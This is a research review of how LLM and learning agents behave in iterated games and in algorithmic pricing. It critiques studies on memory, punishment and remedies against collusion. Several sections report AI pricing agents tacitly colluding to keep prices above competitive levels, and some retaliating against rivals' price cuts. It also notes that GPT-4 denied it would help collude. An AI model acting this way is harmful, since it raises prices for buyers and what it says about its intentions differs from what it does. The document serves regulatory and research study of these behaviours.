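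But defecting was also the most profitable response, because the other agent kept cooperating no matter what GPT-4 did. When the prompt revealed the agent's whole plan, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. So its defection in the original game could have been lasting punishment or simple exploitation. When the prompt instead included a single sentence about the other player sometimes making mistakes, GPT-4 switched from something like grim trigger to a more forgiving strategy and started cooperating again.

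In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested whether erasing old defections helps agents cooperate, using four models from OpenAI and Google. After 14 of 20 rounds, they deleted the opponent's defections from the history, cut the history to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged. Cooperation then fell in every group, and they conclude that erasing the evidence of past defections makes the collapse worse.

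Their own numbers don't support that conclusion. Half of the agents had no history in their prompts to begin with, so there was nothing to erase. The results for the other half were:

| Change to the history after 14 rounds | Change in cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | −10.0 points |
| Opponent's defections removed | −4.2 points |
| Last three rounds only | −7.0 points |
| Last seven rounds only | −9.2 points |

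Cooperation fell most when the history was unaltered. The experiment also provides little evidence about repairing trust, because the opponent always defected. Defection was the best reply before and after the change, and any agent with an altered history would soon see new defections.

Some agents wrote a reflection after each round, and these notes stayed in later prompts even when the history of moves changed. Their cooperation fell by 8.3 points, compared with 2.7 for agents that wrote none. The gap also appeared in the group whose history was unaltered, so erasing the history did not create it. But the notes and the list of moves are both part of an agent's state, in automata terms, so an operator who wants the agent to start afresh has to clear both.

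The format of the history affects how models play, even when it covers the whole game. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), models repeatedly chose routes through a road network in which each road became slower as more players used it. Some models received a full transcript, including their own earlier replies, and others received a summary of the results. Play was steadier and closer to equilibrium with the summary. Telling the models how much better they could have done, instead of what they had earned, had the same effect, as did telling them less about the other players.

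A player who always found the best reply would not need help from the format. But Goodyear and colleagues measured how close the models came to equilibrium, not how much they cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a format that helps models find equilibria might make them defect more.

### How well does a small machine describe these models?

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tried to identify the strategies behind models' moves. They simulated games played by always-cooperate, always-defect, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift, with occasional errors, and trained a classifier to tell the strategies apart. With errors in 5% of moves, the classifier was right about 94% of the time. They applied it to ten-round games played by four language models and kept only the games it classified with more than 90% confidence.

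Among these games, win-stay lose-shift was the most common match for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), while always-cooperate was the most common for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%). Mistral Large's matches were spread fairly evenly over all four machines. So none of the models behaved like the same machine from game to game.

Even these labels are less certain than they look, because the classifier had to choose among four strategies, which did not include grim trigger, and setting aside the uncertain games removes those most likely to show a strategy outside the four. If both players cooperate for ten rounds, three of the four strategies fit perfectly, so Huynh and colleagues counted such games under every strategy that fitted.

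The paper's method of counting strategies seems to have affected its conclusions. In the main analysis, prompts in Arabic and Vietnamese produced the most unconditional defection. An appendix, which appears to use only the classifier's single best guess, reports the most unconditional defection in English and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese. The paper's conclusion also describes Llama as frequently defaulting to always-defect, although win-stay lose-shift ranks first in its results for Llama.

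A better method is to make the opponent defect in a chosen round and see how the model responds, as Akata and colleagues did. Without such a test, the five models that kept cooperating with their copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be following any of several automata.

Small machines capture some of these models' behavior. GPT-4's response to one defection fits a two-state diagram, and Wang and colleagues found short programs that predict stronger models' moves in rock-paper-scissors. But each description holds only for a particular set-up. GPT-OSS-20B cooperates with its copies when given one past round and mostly defects when given ten, and adding a sentence about mistakes changed GPT-4's response to a defection. The machine that plays the game is the model together with its prompt and its method of keeping records. If an operator lengthens the history, changes the format of the summary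 or translates the instructions, the old diagram may no longer apply.

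## Do pricing agents with short memories collude?

Two sellers of similar products face a Prisoner's Dilemma with many possible actions. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can earn even more by undercutting the other. Under tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreement or communication. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it may not cover tacit collusion.

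Much of the research uses a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each unit costs a seller $1 to supply, and a lower price draws some of the rival's buyers but not all of them. With two sellers, the competitive price, meaning the equilibrium of a single round, is $1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge $1.92. With 100 potential buyers a round, the demand formula gives these profits:

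| Seller 1 charges | Seller 2 charges | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.7 | $33.7 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |

The best reply to a price of $1.92 is $1.66. The payoffs of 41, 33.7, 22.3 and 20 correspond to the 4, 3, 1 and 0 of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What one remembered round can do

To deter price cuts, a seller has to notice a cut, punish it, and later return to the high price. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who recall one round and are both defecting cannot tell the first round of a punishment from the third. Sellers can, because they have more than two prices to choose from. Suppose both follow this rule, which uses only the last round's prices:

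| Last round's prices | Both now charge | Each earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.7 |
| Any pair not listed here | $1.47 | $22.3 |
| Both $1.47 | $1.65 | $28.9 |
| Both $1.65 | $1.80 | $32.7 |
| Both $1.80 | $1.92 | $33.7 |

A seller who cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66 gains about $7 in that round and loses about $17 over the next three, so a patient seller won't do it. Neither seller has to count rounds, because the current price shows how far the punishment has gone.

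Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms can arrive at this kind of behaviour by themselves. Their sellers use Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge after every possible pair of last-round prices. With 15 possible prices, the table covers 225 pairs. After each round, the algorithm updates one estimate using the profit it just earned and the highest estimate for the new pair of prices. It tries many prices at random early on and gradually settles on those with the highest estimates.

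These algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. This also happened when costs or demand differed between sellers and when the number of sellers changed.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the test on their own Q-learning sellers, whose prices had settled 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the two versions. In the next round, the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much, and the first seller lost money overall. A seller that maximised only its current profit would also cut its price in response, but by 0.29 to 0.44 times the first seller's cut.

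One remembered round can therefore be enough for collusion, which agrees with the theory. But learning to use it takes far longer than would be practical in most markets, because this kind of training ends only when the preferred price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. The outcome also varies from run to run. *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (Siegieda, 2026) reports simulations of sellers who take turns setting prices, including pairs in which one seller remembered one round and the other remembered none or two. Final prices were spread over a range, which an average conceals.

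### Real punishment or incomplete learning?

A high price alone doesn't prove that the algorithms would punish a price cut. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible. They call this spurious collusion and attribute much of the difference between it and genuine collusion to how and how much the algorithms explore. Critics, including Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, have traced high prices to the details of the learning rule.

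Tran and Yu found a clear case of spurious collusion in a different market, where two traders with private information about an asset earn more if both trade cautiously. Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from the competitive level of trading to the more cautious level of a cartel. But when Tran and Yu made one trader more aggressive, the other did not respond, and the aggressive trader gained. A version that counted only the current round's profit, and so could not be deterred by future punishment, traded even more cautiously.

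The cause was an uncorrected error in the trading algorithms' estimates. Random market noise sometimes made aggressive orders look unprofitable, although they were profitable on average. The algorithm then stopped placing such orders, so its estimate of them was never corrected. The problem disappeared when Tran and Yu also updated the estimates for orders the algorithm had not placed.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, report another possible case. Their sellers offer identical products, so the cheaper one gets every buyer and competition should push prices close to cost. With most standard learning algorithms, it did. But two copies of an algorithm called UCB kept their prices near the highest allowed. UCB tracks only how often it has tried each price and its average profit at that price, not what the rival charges. Perhaps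 identical copies tend to change prices together, so neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other.

If sellers are punishing price cuts, a regulator can try to stop the punishment. If they have failed to learn that a cut would be profitable, the high price may disappear when a better algorithm enters the market.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each copy received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written in the previous round. Its prompt contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit, but no demand formula, no mention of collusion and no indication that the rival was a computer.

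Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt in 21 games each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to experiment and added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but they were much higher with the first prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to a monopolist's. With the second, the average price was $1.69. The models answered that lower prices sell more every time they were asked, so the second prompt must have led to lower prices for some reason other than supplying that fact.

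The 2026 version of the paper repeats the first prompt with GPT-5.2. Across 21 games, the average price was $1.79, and profits were about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both prompts with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between them, though prices were lower. The share of games that ended above the competitive price was 76% with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

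Fish and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that GPT-4 kept its prices up to avoid a price war. For the first, they went back to an earlier point in a game, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set a price again. Its price rose by about 4 cents on average, or 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The notes therefore affect the price, but modestly.

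The other evidence is statistical. With the first prompt, a seller's price tended to be 10 cents lower after its rival's price had been a dollar lower, and half of any change in its own price carried over to the next round. Even if the rival's cut were permanent, these figures would imply a total response of only about 20 cents per dollar, which is less than a seller would cut just to maximise its current profit. Patterns in ordinary play are not strictly comparable with responses to a forced cut, but this is weak evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu also found a similar pattern, at 21 cents per dollar, in a model they had told to care only about the current round.

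### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Tran and Yu test this more directly by forcing price cuts. Of nine language-model sellers that were prompted but not trained in the market, only GPT-5.2 punished the cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have cut its own price by about a third as much. But only two of its eight games reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. These games were shorter than Fish and colleagues', and prices in two of them were still falling at round 100.

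Most of the other models' high prices came from habits that had little to do with the rival. Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, as if the market had switched to another currency. A real equilibrium should have stayed in the same place relative to the competitive and monopoly prices, but in six of seven cases the prices moved relative to those benchmarks. Many of these models also wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

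Tran and Yu then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profits against different rivals. They paired the trained model with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10%. The last column gives the gain or loss to the seller that cut its price, as a share of one round's competitive profit:

| Rival during training | Price between copies | Response to the cut | Result for the seller that cut |
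|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About $1.50 | None | No clear gain or loss |
| Tit for tat, which copied its last price | $2.00 | None | Gains 0.39 |
| A rival that often undercut it | $2.00 | Matches it in full | Loses 0.18 |

The second and third pairs charge the same price and earn almost the same profits, so nobody could distinguish them using sales records. But only one pair would punish a price cut. The model trained against tit for tat had learned to avoid punishment, but not to punish a rival's price cuts.

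The last row comes from the first of nine training runs, and only four of the nine produced a pair that enforced its high price. Even in those four, the threat of retaliation was weak, and only large price cuts were reliably unprofitable. If one seller cuts its price 5% from $2.00 and the other matches it, both end up at $1.90, which is closer to the monopoly price, so the small cut is still profitable.

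The model would have earned more during training if it had punished its rival more harshly. If it had started a price war, with prices well below the competitive level, the rival would have stopped undercutting it for ten rounds. The model never learned to do this because it tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities in each run. When Tran and Yu forced it to start a price war in one out of ten responses, it learned to do so in every run. But in three runs out of four, it later used price wars only in situations like those where it had been forced to. Q-learning sellers, which try every price, learned the price war without help in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

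The theory predicts that players penalized for using memory will drop punishments they never use. None of these sellers faced such a penalty, so the experiments don't test that prediction directly. They do suggest that a model trained only with rivals that never cut their prices may never learn to punish price cuts in the first place, because it gets no practice in responding to them. GPT-5.2 could punish without such practice, presumably because it had learned about price competition elsewhere.

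### When sellers differ in patience or information

In the theory, a threat works only if a seller cares enough about the future and expects its rival to notice a cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, combine the two in a formula. If the rival detects a cut with probability ρ and then punishes it forever, cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least

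(T − R) / (T − R + ρ(R − P)),

where T, R and P are the payoffs for undercutting, for mutual cooperation and for mutual defection. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, this is 1 / (1 + 2ρ). A player whose cuts are always detected needs a δ of 1/3, while one whose cuts are detected a tenth of the time needs 0.83.

Keppo and colleagues tested this in the same market with a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A patient seller's prompt gave a discount factor of 0.95, and an impatient seller's gave zero. In one condition, both sellers were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. Each condition had ten games of up to 1,000 rounds, which ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. They repeated the main conditions with GPT-5-mini, five games each:

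| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1's average price | GPT-5-mini's average price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | $2.31 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | $2.00 |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | $2.09 |
| Both impatient | $1.47 | $1.05 |

Differences between sellers lowered prices in both models. For DeepSeek-R1, the premium over the competitive price fell from 22% to 10% when one seller was impatient and to 7% when one seller could not see the other's prices. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile.

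GPT-5-mini's results are harder to interpret this way. Two patient copies charged far more than the monopoly price. By the demand formula, each would earn only about $24 a round at $2.31, while sellers would earn $32 to $33 at the lower average prices of the unequal pairs. The differences between sellers helped buyers but would also have brought sellers' profits closer to the monopoly level, so they did not make collusion less successful for the sellers.

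The premium that remained in DeepSeek-R1's unequal pairs may not be collusion either. Suppose a patient seller knows that its rival always charges the best reply to its current price. Under the demand formula, the patient seller earns the most by charging about $1.63, and the rival then charges about $1.54. Both prices are above $1.47, though neither seller threatens the other. In the game that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the impatient one $1.60, which looks more like a leader committing to a price than a weakened cartel.

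The seller that could not see its rival's prices had a similar effect. In one game it charged $1.60 in nearly every round, and its rival settled at $1.55. At those prices, the rival earns about $28 a round and the uninformed seller about $25, both more than they would earn under competition.

The theory also doesn't fully explain why hiding the rival's prices made such a difference. With a discount factor of 0.95, a detection rate of 3 or 4% should be enough to deter cuts from the monopoly price. The less-informed seller could see its own sales, which would fall from 37 units to 22 if the rival cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66. Demand had no random noise, so a sharp fall in sales at an unchanged price could only mean that the rival had cut its price, but the seller seems not to have used this information.

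Adding more sellers also reduced prices, though less than the reported figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The demand formula gives a lower competitive price as sellers are added:

| Patient sellers | Average price | Premium over $1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Premium over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
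| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers reached exactly the price a monopolist with three products would charge. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but the lowest final price still averaged 15% above the competitive level.

When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a less capable 14-billion-parameter one, prices took more than twice as long to converge but ended almost as high as between two copies of the larger model. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning seller disrupted collusion more. The two sellers did not converge within 1,000 rounds, and prices ended 2 to 8% above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues connect this with Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all the local competitors had adopted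 it.

### Does the form of the record matter?

Bichler and colleagues tested two ways of giving language-model sellers their history, in the market where the cheaper seller gets every buyer. In the first, each model received a list of past prices, including its rival's, and chose a new price every round. Two such sellers could keep prices well above the competitive level. In the second, each model received a summary of how profitable its own prices had been. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigned a probability to each possible price, and a program drew the seller's prices from those probabilities. Two of these sellers moved towards the competitive level.

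A summary of its own profits gives a seller little basis for punishing a rival, because it shows that a high price is no longer profitable but not who cut prices first. The model then puts less weight on high prices, whether or not its rival would have returned to them. But the two set-ups differ in several ways, so the shorter record may not be the whole reason. For example, a seller that can change its plans only every 25 rounds is also slow to punish.

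Prices were less stable when one seller had the raw record and the other could not see its rival's prices. The first seller set a high price, and the second learned to charge slightly less. The first then briefly cut its price to win back some sales before raising it again. Both prices could stay above cost without settling at a fixed level.

Longer histories often made language models less cooperative, as noted earlier, but Fish and colleagues' sellers kept prices high with 100 past rounds visible. The record's contents may matter more than its length. Fish and colleagues also found that GPT-4 relied heavily on its own notes. As the only seller in a market, it found the monopoly price in all 12 games with its notes, but in only six when the researchers erased them after every round, even though it could still see the last 100 rounds of results.

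### Stopping sellers from retaliating

If threats hold prices up, a regulator could try to remove the threats. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, do this by changing the reward that a learning algorithm receives in training. Their method, CURB, measures how much a seller's probabilities of charging each price differ depending on whether its rival has cooperated or defected. It then subtracts a penalty proportional to that difference from the seller's reward.

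In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always-cooperate responds the same way whether the other player cooperated or defected, so it incurs no penalty. Tit for tat responds in opposite ways and incurs the full penalty, so either of two tit-for-tat players would do better by switching to always-cooperate. CURB is designed to cause the same unravelling that a small penalty for memory causes in the theory.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that with a large enough penalty, no stable outcome of this learning process depends on threats of punishment. A second part of the method steers the algorithms towards the competitive outcome, but it has no such guarantee. In their experiments, CURB substantially reduced collusion among Q-learning sellers, whether they chose prices or quantities. It also worked in the pricing game when sellers used a neural network instead of a table.

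CURB would also penalize ordinary competition. The penalty depends on how often a seller's response differs, not by how much, so a seller that always lowers its price from $1.80 to $1.79 after a rival's cut would pay as much as one that drops it to $1.20. Sellers that always charge the single-round equilibrium price pay nothing, but in real markets costs and demand change. If a rival found a cheaper supplier and lowered its price, a seller that responded would pay a penalty, even though its response would benefit buyers.

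CURB also has no effect on high prices that don't depend on threats. Two of Tran and Yu's models that had been trained against tit for tat charged $2.00 and ignored each other's cuts, so CURB's penalty for them would be zero. It would also be zero for a model that sets too high a price out of habit. Because CURB works through training, an operator cannot apply it to a language model that it only prompts. A seller would also have to accept lower profits voluntarily, or a regulator would have to check how the seller trained its algorithm.

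Another approach is to limit what agents can remember by hiding rivals' prices from them. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, hiding the prices from one seller was enough. They see this as support for the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement restricts the use of competitors' nonpublic data. Many retail prices are public, however, and a seller who can't see rivals' prices is slower to respond to a genuine price cut. The seller's loss may be moderate. Bichler and colleagues' agents with summarised records still earned more than standard learning algorithms that were slow to adapt, mainly by undercutting them.

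### Rules that leave sellers free to respond

Garra tested three remedies that don't restrict memory or retaliation. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not eliminate the premium. Charging sellers for expected damages, which grew with the overcharge, brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the difference between the two prompts. These damages depend on a seller's price and not on how it reacts to its rival, so a seller can still match a competitor's cut without owing more. Adding a competitor that set its prices at random had the largest effect, pushing the other sellers below the competitive price for that market.

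In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language models decided how much of several products to supply. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm specialising in different products. A separate program watched the public results for signs of such a division and applied penalties from a published set of rules. The rules listed the possible legal states of a firm, what would move it from one state to another, and how it could regain good standing. They are much like a finite automaton that punishes collusion instead of price cuts.

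Severe collusion fell from 50% of games to 5.6% across six pairings of models, with 90 games under each set of rules. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tried banning collusion in the prompt without any penalties, but this brought no reliable improvement.

Other experiments with prompts have had very different results. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion without explaining how, and the price between two patient sellers fell from $2.31 to $1.04. At that price, barely above cost, each seller would earn about $2 a round, compared with $22 under normal competition. A prompt may therefore do too little or too much, depending on the model and the market. Asking a model about its intentions can't replace testing it either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.
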